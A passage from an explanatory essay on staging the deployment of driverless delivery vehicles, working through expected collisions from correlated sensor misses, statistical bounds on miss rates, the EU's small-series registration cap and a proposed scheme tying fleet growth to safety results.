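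Suppose the delivery vehicle's developer starts with 100 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day. In a year they meet about 3,650 pedestrians who step into their path. If the sensors always miss the same pedestrians, one in every thousand, the fleet can expect three or four collisions and about 0.4 deaths. There is a 97% chance of at least one collision that exposes the problem. A fleet of 1,500 would have about 55 collisions and five or six deaths in the same year if nobody intervened.

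If the small fleet has no joint miss all year, the 95% upper bound on the joint rate is about one in 1,200. That rules out the worst case but is still eight times the limit. Another year with 1,500 vehicles and no joint miss would lower the bound to about one in 18,000, which is within the limit. If the operator counted only deaths, 1,500 vehicles would have to run for about five and a half years without one to support the top claim directly. Staging therefore works best when the operator looks for the events that lead to deaths rather than waiting for deaths.

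The EU already has a form of staging. Driverless vehicles approved under its small-series scheme are limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this cap first for automated valet parking, where the vehicle drives itself in a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. Starting with valet parking fits the case for starting at low speeds, but the cap does not tie growth to results, so a manufacturer could register 4,500 vehicles of one type in three years whether or not the first 1,500 performed well.

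A better scheme would set the conditions for each expansion in advance, such as the highest acceptable rate of joint misses and the number of encounters needed to estimate it. It would also state which events halt the expansion and which software changes restart the count of encounters. The pedestrians still would not have consented, so Eriksson's objection stands to that extent, but the scheme would limit how many of them are exposed while the developer finds out whether the top claim is true.
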